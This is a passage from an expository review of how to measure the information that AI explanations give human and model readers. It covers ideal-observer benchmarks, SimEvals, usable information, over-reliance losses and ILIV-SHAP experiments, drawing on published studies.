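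The theoretic value was about 0.12 points per patient, or roughly 25% of the prior-only baseline. Never ordering a biopsy scores 0.5, so the baseline must be about 0.5 and the benchmark about 0.62. At most about half the patients can be ill, since otherwise ordering a biopsy for everyone would raise the baseline well above 0.5. Someone who knew every patient's true state would then score at most about 0.75, a gain of 0.25 over the baseline. The features therefore provide about half or more of that gain, and no explanation computed from them can provide the rest.

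These numbers depend on the scores, and the 0.5 for ordering no biopsy was only an example. If it were 0.9, the ideal reader would order a biopsy only when the chance of illness was above 90%, and X-rays that rarely gave such certainty would be worth little. When the right utility is unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis over a range of thresholds. For a yes-or-no state, if one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every task.

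They compared four explanations of a model that predicted the heart problem from the X-rays: importance scores from LIME, importance scores from SHAP, a similar patient with the same prediction, and a similar patient with the opposite prediction. The similar patients provided more information on their own than the importance scores did, but every explanation's independent value was far below 0.12. With only the explanation, a doctor would lack most of the useful information. Seeing the X-ray as well would supply it, but the doctor would still need to extract it from the image.

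The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which means the unaided decisions contained almost none of the information in the X-rays. But Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' written reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, rather than collecting them from doctors. The radiologists had not written those reports to predict a blood test result, so the 0.12 is weak evidence of how much real doctors would miss.

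## Can a trained model stand in for the ideal reader?

To calculate the ideal reader's score, a researcher has to know how often each signal occurs with each state. These frequencies were easy to find for the car park, which had only four charts. But no two hotel reviews are alike. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 reviews, each labelled genuine or fake, and estimates the probabilities by counting. Each review occurs only once, so the count makes its label look certain. A reader who used these probabilities would be right about every review in the collection, even if the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Guo and colleagues warn that benchmarks for texts and images can look perfect for this reason alone.

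Researchers therefore use substitutes for the exact calculation:

| Substitute | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar signals | Treat similar cases as one signal and count how often each state occurs in the group | The groups may hide details that people can use |
| Training a model on the task | Train it on some cases with the correct answers and test it on others | It may be a poor model, or receive clues that people did not get |
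| Prompting a general language model | Ask it to do the task without special training | It has not learned how these explanations relate to the truth, and may know the answer from elsewhere |

### Grouping similar cases

Guo and colleagues' procedure randomly splits the cases in half. It groups similar explanations, then divides the cases that share a prediction and an explanation group into smaller groups by their features. For each small group, it counts how often each state occurs in the first half and uses those counts to pick the best action. If the resulting policy scores noticeably better on the first half than on the second, the groups are too small and the counts partly reflect chance. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring grouping that passes this check.

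Each small group falls within one prediction and one explanation group, so knowing the small group is enough to know both. This preserves the rule that an explanation adds no information beyond the features and the prediction.

But a group may contain a genuine review and a fake one that differ in a single telling detail. The benchmark doesn't use that detail, so a person who notices it could beat the benchmark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that participants should see the grouped signals too, though it is hard to see how to show someone a group of reviews in a useful way. In the earlier studies they reanalysed, participants had read the original texts, so the benchmarks for those studies are estimates of the ceiling, and people could in principle exceed them.

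### Training a model on what people see

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues present SimEvals, a method for picking out explanations worth testing on people, not for predicting people's scores. The researcher collects items like those participants would see, each with its correct answer. For each candidate explanation, the researcher trains a separate model observer on some of the items and tests it on the others. The training corresponds to the practice with feedback that people get.

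Chen and colleagues compared model observers with people on three tasks. The first, forward simulation, used records from the 1994 US census. The reader had to predict whether a model would put a person's income above $50,000.

In the second task, the reader saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether a model would raise the price if the item were longer. The researchers recruited 80 people online and divided them equally into four groups. Three groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and the fourth saw none. Everyone practised on 15 items with feedback, then answered 15 more without it.

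The explanations in this task were importance scores for height and length, which LIME and SHAP calculate differently. LIME fits a simple linear model to the explained model's behaviour around one item, so a positive score for length means that the price rises with length for similar items. A SHAP score measures how far the item's length moves its price above or below the average. The two scores can have opposite signs, because a table may owe part of its high price to its length even if making it longer would lower the price.

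In the third task, the reader had to detect whether an income model was trained on faulty data, in which the average age, 38, replaced some high earners' true ages. Another 80 people saw scatterplots that summarised 1,000 cases at a time.

The table gives the percentages of correct answers. The model observer had 16 training examples in the first two tasks. Anchors are rules under which the model being explained nearly always makes the same prediction. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

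| Task | Explanation | Model observer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Longer furniture | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
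| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The method worked as a screening tool, because wherever one explanation gave the model observer a large advantage, it also helped people more. No explanation was best throughout, since LIME was the only one that helped with the furniture but the least useful for finding faulty data.

### From accuracy to efficiency

Chen and colleagues did not calculate efficiencies, but their results allow a rough estimate. In an unbiased choice between two equally likely answers, z(proportion correct) rises in proportion to d′, so

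efficiency = (z(people's accuracy) ÷ z(model observer's accuracy))²

For forward simulation with LIME, z is 0.91 for people and 1.57 for the model observer, an efficiency of about 34%. Efficiency is 32% with Anchors and 35% without an explanation. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that people used about a third of the available information in each condition, and that they did best with LIME because it contained more information, not because it was easier to read.

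However, the human scores come from an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020). Students saw 16 example cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. After studying explanations of the same 16 examples, they predicted the new cases again. They never saw explanations of the new cases, whereas the model observer received one for every case in its test. The human scores also include a second kind of test, in which students predicted the model's response to an altered version of a case. The experiment had only 32 students across ten combinations of data and explanation. The students' improvement with LIME has a margin of uncertainty of 8.8 points, which alone would allow an efficiency anywhere between 15% and 71%.

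The furniture task allows a fairer comparison because people and the model observer did the same task after about the same amount of practice. People's efficiency with LIME was about 10%, but the margin of error runs from 1% to 32%. This looks like failed extraction, because the sign of one number on the screen nearly always gave the answer and many participants did not discover this. Others did, and individual scores varied so widely that an efficiency based on the average describes few participants.

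Instructions can also cause people to misread an explanation. In a pilot study by Chen and colleagues, a fuller description of the importance scores led several participants to think that a positive score for length always meant a longer item would cost more. The researchers shortened the description so that people would learn from the feedback instead.

The formula can't be used for SHAP in the faulty-data task, because the model observer made no mistakes and its z is infinite. A researcher could fix this by showing fewer cases at a time, instead of adding noise as vision scientists do. With ten cases instead of 1,000, the model observer's accuracy falls to 84%, and testing people with ten cases would give a usable ratio.

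Squaring also hides scores below chance, because it removes the minus sign. With only the model's predictions, people detected faulty data 40.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Their z is −0.24 and the model observer's is 0.45, so the formula gives an efficiency of 28%, which looks ordinary. For SHAP in the furniture task, it gives 1,200%. We should check that both accuracies are clearly above 50% before calculating an efficiency.

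### A failed model does not show that information is missing

A model observer's success on new cases shows that its input contained the necessary information, but its failure doesn't show that the information was missing, because a better model might still succeed. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, call trained networks "approximate ideal observers" because they aren't guaranteed to reach the best possible score. They add that people outperform such networks on many tasks.

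In the SimEvals furniture task with LIME, the main model observer was right 92.9% of the time after only four training examples. Chen and colleagues also tried an observer built from decision trees, which scored 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A researcher who had tried only the decision trees, with 16 examples, would have concluded that the LIME scores were useless.

A network's accuracy also depends on its design. For the faulty-data task, the researchers compared two networks that each received 100 cases with SHAP scores. One added up its internal summaries of the cases and was right 99.8% of the time. The other placed the summaries side by side and was right 57.9% of the time with the same training data. It needed 4.5 times as much data to match the first network.

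An efficiency calculated from a model observer is therefore an upper limit, provided the model observer had no unfair advantage, because the ideal reader might do better than the model. In forward simulation without an explanation, the model observer improved from 82.3% after 16 training examples to 88.7% after 1,000, which lowers people's calculated efficiency from 35% to 20%. The smaller training set is fairer for judging how well people used what they had a chance to learn. The larger one comes closer to the ideal reader, but the lower efficiency then partly reflects people's lack of experience.

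A model observer can also miss the value of an explanation that helps people use their private knowledge, because the model has no such knowledge. Guo and colleagues criticise SimEvals on these grounds. Their example is a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, from which a trained observer would gain nothing.

### Information that a particular reader can use

An encrypted message contains the sender's plans, but only someone who can decrypt it can learn them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate their definition of usable information, which Lu and colleagues later applied to brain scans. It measures how much a reader's predictions of a target can improve when the reader belongs to a specified class:

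I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here Y is the target, X is what the reader receives, ∅ is an empty input and V is the class of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The last term is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y | X) ]

where f(Y | X) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true answer. (Strictly, it is the value that the best predictors approach, since there may be no single best one.)

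Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often. Without an explanation, the best predictor gives each answer a probability of 50%, so its surprise is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. Suppose that with the explanation, the best predictor in the class is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Its average surprise is 0.47 bits, so the explanation contains 0.53 bits of usable information for that class.

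If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon information. If V is limited, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting the message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the total information does not increase.

Limiting the class also helps with the 1,000 unique reviews. The class of all predictors includes one that has memorised every review and its label, which is why the naive benchmark is perfect. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a limited class, estimates approach the true value as the sample grows, with tighter guarantees for simpler classes. But the result applies only to the chosen class, and nobody can write down the class of predictors that people belong to.

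A related measure is the information that an explanation adds to something the reader already knows, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls usable conditional information. In the same notation, it is

H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, Z)

where W is what the reader already knows and Z is the addition. This is useful for scoring written rationales, in which a model justifies its answer in ordinary language. Let W be a question and the model's answer, Z the rationale, and Y the model's answer to a related question. A rationale that only repeats the original answer then scores zero, however well written it is.

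These scores are averages. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value for a single item can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better without the input. A rationale can therefore be useful on average and still mislead the reader in particular cases.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

A model observer may also succeed by copying an answer contained in the explanation. In the forward simulation task, each LIME explanation included the output of the simple model LIME had fitted. Since that model imitates the one being explained, its output was usually the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues kept only the feature weights, the model observer's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, slightly below its accuracy with Anchors.

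If we use the lower figure, people's efficiency with LIME is 69%, not 34%. So we cannot conclude from these data that people read all the explanations equally well and that LIME simply contained more information. SHAP has a less obvious leak, because its scores add up to the model's output relative to a fixed starting value. An observer that learns to add them can recover the answer, and the SimEvals observer was right 99.3% of the time after 1,000 examples.

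Leaked answers are real information, and people could copy them too, but copying them teaches a reader nothing about how the model will treat a case that comes without an explanation. Hase and Bansal prevented copying by explaining one set of cases and testing students on another. They also measured how well students did after studying the same examples without explanations, so that familiarity with the examples would not count as a benefit of the explanations.

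Student-model evaluations apply the same idea to machines. In one by Pruthi and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples with or without explanations. An explanation's value is how much it improves the student's imitation. The design resembles the hotel review study, in which people saw the highlighted words only during training. But the student models' results differed considerably from those of people in the same project, so a good student model does not necessarily learn from explanations the way people do.

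### When the reader already knows the answer

Readers can often predict a model's output by working out the correct answer and assuming the model gets it right. Hase and Bansal's model for the census data was correct about 83% of the time, so someone who knew everyone's true income could have predicted its outputs with about 83% accuracy without learning anything about the model. To prevent this, the researchers chose test cases so that the model was right half the time, among both high and low earners. They also required an answer to every question, since readers who may skip questions can look accurate by answering only the easy ones.

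With these controls, most of the benefits disappeared or were too small to detect. Across the two kinds of test, LIME improved students' accuracy by 11 points on the census data but by only 1 point on film reviews. None of the other four kinds of explanation clearly helped overall on either dataset, although one based on typical examples helped students predict how the model would respond to altered cases.

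The furniture task needed a different control, because a model observer could have memorised the lengths at which a particular pricing model raises the price. Chen and colleagues therefore used a new pricing model for each item. They also told participants to ignore anything they knew about real furniture prices.

### Language models as readers of other models' explanations

Language models can read written explanations without task-specific training, but they also have a great deal of knowledge about the world built in. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem this causes. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that it compared their weights. A reader must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help much, because the reader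 needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

Mayne and colleagues avoided such questions by using pairs of similar cases from real datasets, such as two patients who differ in at most two recorded features. One of 18 language models judged the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers and predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The 7,000 pairs covered topics from heart disease to moral dilemmas.

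The researchers measured the share of the readers' errors that the explanations removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For one of the models, Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the readers' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which removed 36% of their errors. The share ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. It also depended on the reader:

| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of errors removed |
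|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The stronger readers predicted better overall but gained less from the explanations. This fits the general rule that an explanation helps a reader less when the reader can already work out more from the case alone. The gain measured with one language model therefore depends on the model as well as the explanation.

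Some of the gain came from correcting the readers' bias toward predicting a change in the answer. When the explained model gave the same answer to both cases, the reader Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. A general hint that models usually give the same answer to both cases might have produced some of this improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depended on the model explaining itself by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the share of errors removed fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. In the other four families, the drop was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some information that an outsider lacks. But the unrelated models' explanations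 still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

The readers could not have reached 100%, because the explained models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would remove 77.8% of the errors, while the explanations removed 35.6%. This reader already knows the model, so we can't tell from its score whether the explanations lacked the remaining information or the readers failed to extract it. Training a reader on many of these explanations, as in SimEvals, could show that they contained more information than the untrained readers found.

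For 6% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. A reader who understood the explanation and trusted it would wrongly predict that the model would stay on course again. An ideal reader would know how often the model breaks its stated principles and would trust them accordingly.

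Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people and language models as readers. They saw a yes-or-no question with a model's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. With GPT-4's explanations, 28 volunteers improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, although their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Across explanations from three models, a weaker language model reader gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15.

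People and the language models were tested under different conditions, so this contrast may not show that the explanations contained a lot of information that people failed to extract. People saw only a subset of the questions and had to guess every time. The language models could apparently decline to guess, which would explain why the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions without explanations. Some of its gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer.

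The volunteers' comments show some failures of extraction. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. Others did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly. On the questions both answered, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Researchers therefore still have to test people to find out what they will do with an explanation.

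## What do the comparisons show when people use explanations to make decisions?

Many explanations, such as highlighted words or similar cases, appear beside an AI's suggested answer, and a person decides whether to agree with it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues applied their benchmarks to two earlier experiments with this setup. Explanations improved people's decisions in one and made almost no difference in the other.

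### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The genuine reviews came from a travel website, and paid online workers invented the others. In Arora and colleagues' study, people instead guessed how a classifier would label a review.

The AI was a linear classifier that judged 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each participant judged 20 reviews with one kind of help, and 80 people received each kind.

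| What people saw besides the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of the ten most influential words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues measured the behavioural value of each explanation by comparison with the group that saw only the verdict. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13) and examples raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11).

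They also estimated the potential gain, the most an ideal reader could improve on the prior-only baseline. An ideal reader who saw the heatmap or the examples but not the review would achieve about 40% to 50% of this gain. The decisions people made without an explanation contained only about 20% of it, so people had a lot of room to improve.

Guo and colleagues estimated these percentages by grouping similar reviews, and they had to recreate the explanations because the dataset did not include the originals. Their benchmark may also be too high. They equate that 20% with about 0.1 in accuracy, so the whole potential gain would be about 0.5. Guessing already scores 0.5, so their ideal reader would almost never be wrong, but a classifier trained on about 1,280 similar reviews was wrong 13% of the time. Rounding may explain part of the discrepancy.

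The diagnosis holds regardless of the estimate, because the AI's accuracy is known. Anyone who copied every AI verdict would have scored 87%, so the people who scored 72.5% with heatmaps had enough information on the screen and failed to use it. Part of the shortfall arose because most groups, unlike an ideal reader, did not know how accurate the AI was. But the group that did know still fell 12 points short.

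### Why random highlights also helped

Lai and Tan gave another group the AI's verdict and a heatmap that highlighted as many words as the real one, but at random. The random highlights add nothing for an ideal reader who has the review, yet they raised accuracy by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10), about 70% of the real heatmap's effect.

The likely reason is that the AI was right far more often than people were, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. They agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Suppose they were equally likely to agree whether the AI was right or wrong. Their accuracy would then be

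0.87 × t + 0.13 × (1 − t)

where t is the share of verdicts they accepted. The first term counts the correct verdicts they accepted, and the second counts the wrong ones they rejected. For the real heatmap this gives 71.2%, close to the actual 72.5%. The difference in agreement would also put the real heatmap about 4 points ahead of the random one, and the actual lead was about 3.

People agreed with the AI more often when they saw the real heatmap than when they saw a random one. Lai and Tan take this as evidence that people understood something in the real heatmap, beyond a "placebo effect". They may be right, because influential words could look more convincing than random ones. But people who understood when to trust the AI should have accepted its correct verdicts more often than its wrong ones. That difference was statistically significant with the random heatmap but not with the real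 one.

On these figures, only about 3 points of the 10-point gain could come from which words were highlighted. The rest came from having highlights at all, and it would disappear if the AI were no better than the people it advised. Without the random heatmap, a researcher would probably have credited the whole gain to the choice of words. Lai and Tan found a similar effect when they told people how accurate the AI was. People accepted more of its verdicts when told it was right only 50% of the time than when told nothing about its accuracy.

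### When people already have the information

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues looked at eight earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations seemed to improve decisions. In every one, the AI would have done better alone. They therefore designed tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people could not do well just by copying the AI.

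In two of the tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI judged 84% of them correctly. About 100 people took part in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, highlights supporting both answers, or an adaptive mix that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. Another group saw an adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand.

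On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence. With highlights supporting the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Guo and colleagues calculated eight behavioural values for the two sets of reviews, and all lay between −0.02 and 0.01. The clearest effect was a drop in accuracy of 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) when people were shown both sides of the beer reviews.

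The highlights contained useful information. For the book reviews, an ideal reader who saw only the highlights supporting the AI's answer would get about half of the potential gain. But for most of the explanations, an ideal reader who already had people's decisions would score hardly any better by also seeing the explanation, because people had already used the information in it.

An explanation can also be redundant, meaning that it repeats information people already have. This is a third diagnosis, besides missing information and failed extraction. For example, a colleague's reading of a thermometer doesn't help you if you have already read it yourself. Researchers can't detect redundancy from the explanation or from people's final scores, so they also need to know what people decide without the explanation.

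| Diagnosis | What the ideal reader's scores show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The score is low even with everything on the screen | Provide more information |
| Failed extraction | The explanation would improve on people's earlier decisions, but people do not improve | Change the format or train readers |
| Redundancy | The explanation is useful alone but adds nothing to people's earlier decisions | Drop it, or explain something people overlook |

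The near-zero effects on people were measured directly, but an estimated benchmark is needed to tell whether the explanations were redundant or people failed to extract the information in them. Guo and colleagues again grouped similar signals, which can make an explanation look more redundant than it is if the grouping loses useful detail.

Scoring only accuracy can have the same effect. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, and an explanation independently points to the right answer 80% of the time. When the two agree, their answer is 94% likely to be right, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Someone who combines them perfectly is still right only 80% of the time, so the explanation adds no value when only accuracy is scored. It would be valuable to someone who could bet more when the two agree.

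Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted, before the experiment, that these explanations would not work. As a general rule, that claim is too strong. The highlighted digit in the earlier example would also add nothing to people's guesses by itself, but it lets people answer correctly by showing them where to look. An explanation that is redundant by this measure could likewise help people find something in the review, though the experiment showed that these highlights did not.

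The highlights did affect people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. In Lai and Tan's experiment, a similar increase in acceptance improved accuracy because the AI was much more accurate than the people.

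### Trusting the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this count mixes two problems. People may accept the AI's advice too often overall, or they may accept it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

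Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Always siding with the AI gives 60 correct answers. An ideal decision-maker who could tell who was right each time would get all 100. The person sides with the AI 70 times and is right 50 of those times. They keep their own answer the other 30 times and are right 20 times, for a total of 70 correct answers.

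The person sided with the AI 70 times, ten more than the ideal decision-maker would. If the ideal decision-maker must also side with the AI 70 times but can choose the cases, it gets 90 right, so siding with the AI too often accounts for 10 lost correct answers. The person got only 70 right, and the other 20 were lost by choosing the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the possible improvement:

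reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R∅)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R∅)

Here R is the ideal decision-maker's score, Rₘ is its score when it has to side with the AI as often as the person does, and B is the person's score. R∅ is the score from always following either the AI or the person, whichever is better overall. In the example, reliance loss is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, and discrimination loss is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. A researcher who counted only the 20 wrong answers the person accepted might tell people to trust the AI less, but correcting how often they follow it would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

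They applied this split to the third task in Bansal and colleagues' study, which used 20 logic questions of the kind found in law school admission tests, each with four possible answers. The AI was right on 65%, about as often as people in a pilot study. Because no automatic method could explain the AI's answers well, Bansal and colleagues wrote the explanations with the help of a test-preparation book. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further.

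Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people trust the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people sided with the AI more often than they should, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from siding with it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. If this is right, general warnings about the AI's accuracy will not help much, and people need explanations that help them recognise which answers are wrong.

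The benchmark for this result is also an estimate, and a generous one. Guo and colleagues first scored the ideal decision-maker on the same data it had learned from, so it knew too much about which questions the AI would get wrong, which inflates discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions after grouping similar signals together. But their check for overfitting splits the trials at random, and everyone answered the same 20 questions, so the same questions can appear in both halves. The benchmark may therefore still assume knowledge of the AI's mistakes on these particular questions. Discrimination loss may well still be the larger loss on new questions, but its size is uncertain.

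Another problem with the study is that different people worked with and without the AI. We don't know what each person with AI help would have answered alone, so the unaided answers have to come from other people. An experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, avoided this problem in one of its two conditions by having people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, these people had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's answer from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have helped them rely on the AI about as often as they should, without helping them tell when it was right.

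The result was different in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did barely better than chance. Their judgments could add almost nothing to the AI's, so the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly above the AI alone. Since the best policy was to accept nearly every AI verdict, this experiment could hardly show whether explanations help people and AI combine their strengths.

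### Measuring what the AI could add

If an explanation can fail because people already know what it tells them, a designer could start by finding out what they don't know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, which Guo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, offers a way to do this. The complementary value of a signal is

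R(D, V) − R(D)

where D is people's decisions and V is the new signal, such as the AI's prediction. It is the improvement an ideal reader would gain from adding the signal to decisions people have already made. Guo and colleagues estimate it by training one model to predict the truth from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal together. They then compare the scores of the best actions based on each model's predictions.

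This approach has been applied to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's first judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%. This is failed extraction, since more than half of the information in the AI's predictions did not reach people's final judgments. The total available information is a rough estimate, because it is based on seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as whether a face flickers. But the comparison between 65% and 30% does not depend on the total, since both are shares of it.

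The same method can show what people overlooked. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgments more than it would have improved the AI's, so an explanation that pointed out flickering might have helped them.

The choice of trained model can change the estimates considerably. For a set of chest X-rays, the estimated value of the images was 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 on the same scale with three kinds of model. Guo and colleagues prove that one kind of error in these estimates is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But the proof covers only mistakes that could be corrected by replacing each of the model's decisions with a better one. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated even though it uses no information from the X-rays.

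### An explanation of what people miss

Guo and colleagues also used complementary value to modify SHAP explanations. Ordinary SHAP reveals the features to the model in different orders, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages the results. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, reveals the features in the same way but records how much the resulting prediction would improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has people's judgments.

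Suppose an AI lowers its estimate of a house's price by $10,000 because the house is old and by another $10,000 because the materials are poor. SHAP gives both features the same score. If people already allow for the age but overlook the materials, ILIV-SHAP gives most of the credit to the materials.

To test this, the researchers asked 421 people to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person first priced 12 houses alone, using six features. The researchers had disguised two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered values, so people could not interpret them. Each person then saw an AI's estimate for each house and could revise their guess.

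One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the first AI's predictions could improve people's guesses more, with an estimated complementary value of 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other.

One group of participants saw no explanation, a second saw SHAP scores, and a third saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP rated most useful to people. The researchers calculated these ratings from guesses they had collected earlier from other people. The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell by after people saw the AI's estimate.

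| Explanation | AI with all six features | AI with four readable features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights reduced error by 1.06 points more than SHAP alone, which increased the benefit people got from the AI by about 18%. With the four-feature AI, the highlights made people do worse by 0.91 points. Guo and colleagues had expected the highlights to work when the AI had enough information to add, and the four-feature AI had less to add.

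They had also expected people to do better overall with the six-feature AI, because of its higher complementary value. The average reductions were 6.24 and 5.96 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without highlights, people did slightly better with the four-feature AI. So the extra information in the six-feature AI's estimates seems to have helped people only when highlights showed them where it was. This is consistent with people failing to extract the information on their own, which the highlights may have partly corrected.

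This gain is calculated directly from people's guesses, so its size does not depend on the estimated benchmark. The researchers also knew which AI could add more information, because they had hidden the meaning of two features themselves. In a real task, they would have to rely on the estimate, and the highlights could point to the wrong features.

The reported p-value of 0.002 for the gain over SHAP is probably too small. It matches a test that treats all 1,788 revised guesses in the two groups as independent, although each person made 12 of them. If some people benefit much more from AI help than others, the real uncertainty is larger.

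No group saw random highlights, which had accounted for much of the gain in the hotel review experiment. Two results make a similar effect less likely here. Highlights did not help with the four-feature AI. With the six-feature AI, the final guesses of people who saw highlights were on average no closer to the AI's estimates than the SHAP group's. The people who saw highlights therefore seem to have gained from using the estimates more selectively, but testing whether the choice of features was responsible would require a group with random highlights.

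## What do they show for explanations of a model's internal workings?

A heatmap on a hotel review explains one decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the computations inside neural networks to try to explain what the parts of a model respond to. Someone who knew this might predict how the model will behave on new inputs or discover that it has learned something its developers did not intend.

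Researchers often start with single neurons, also called units. For each input, a neuron produces a number called its activation, and researchers look for inputs that make this number high. The results can be confusing because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as month names and types of cheese. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these mixtures. It converts the list of activations at one point in the model into a much longer list, where almost every entry is zero, and can roughly rebuild the original list from it. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature. Ideally, one feature responds only to months and another only to cheeses. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that an autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so a language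 model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common.

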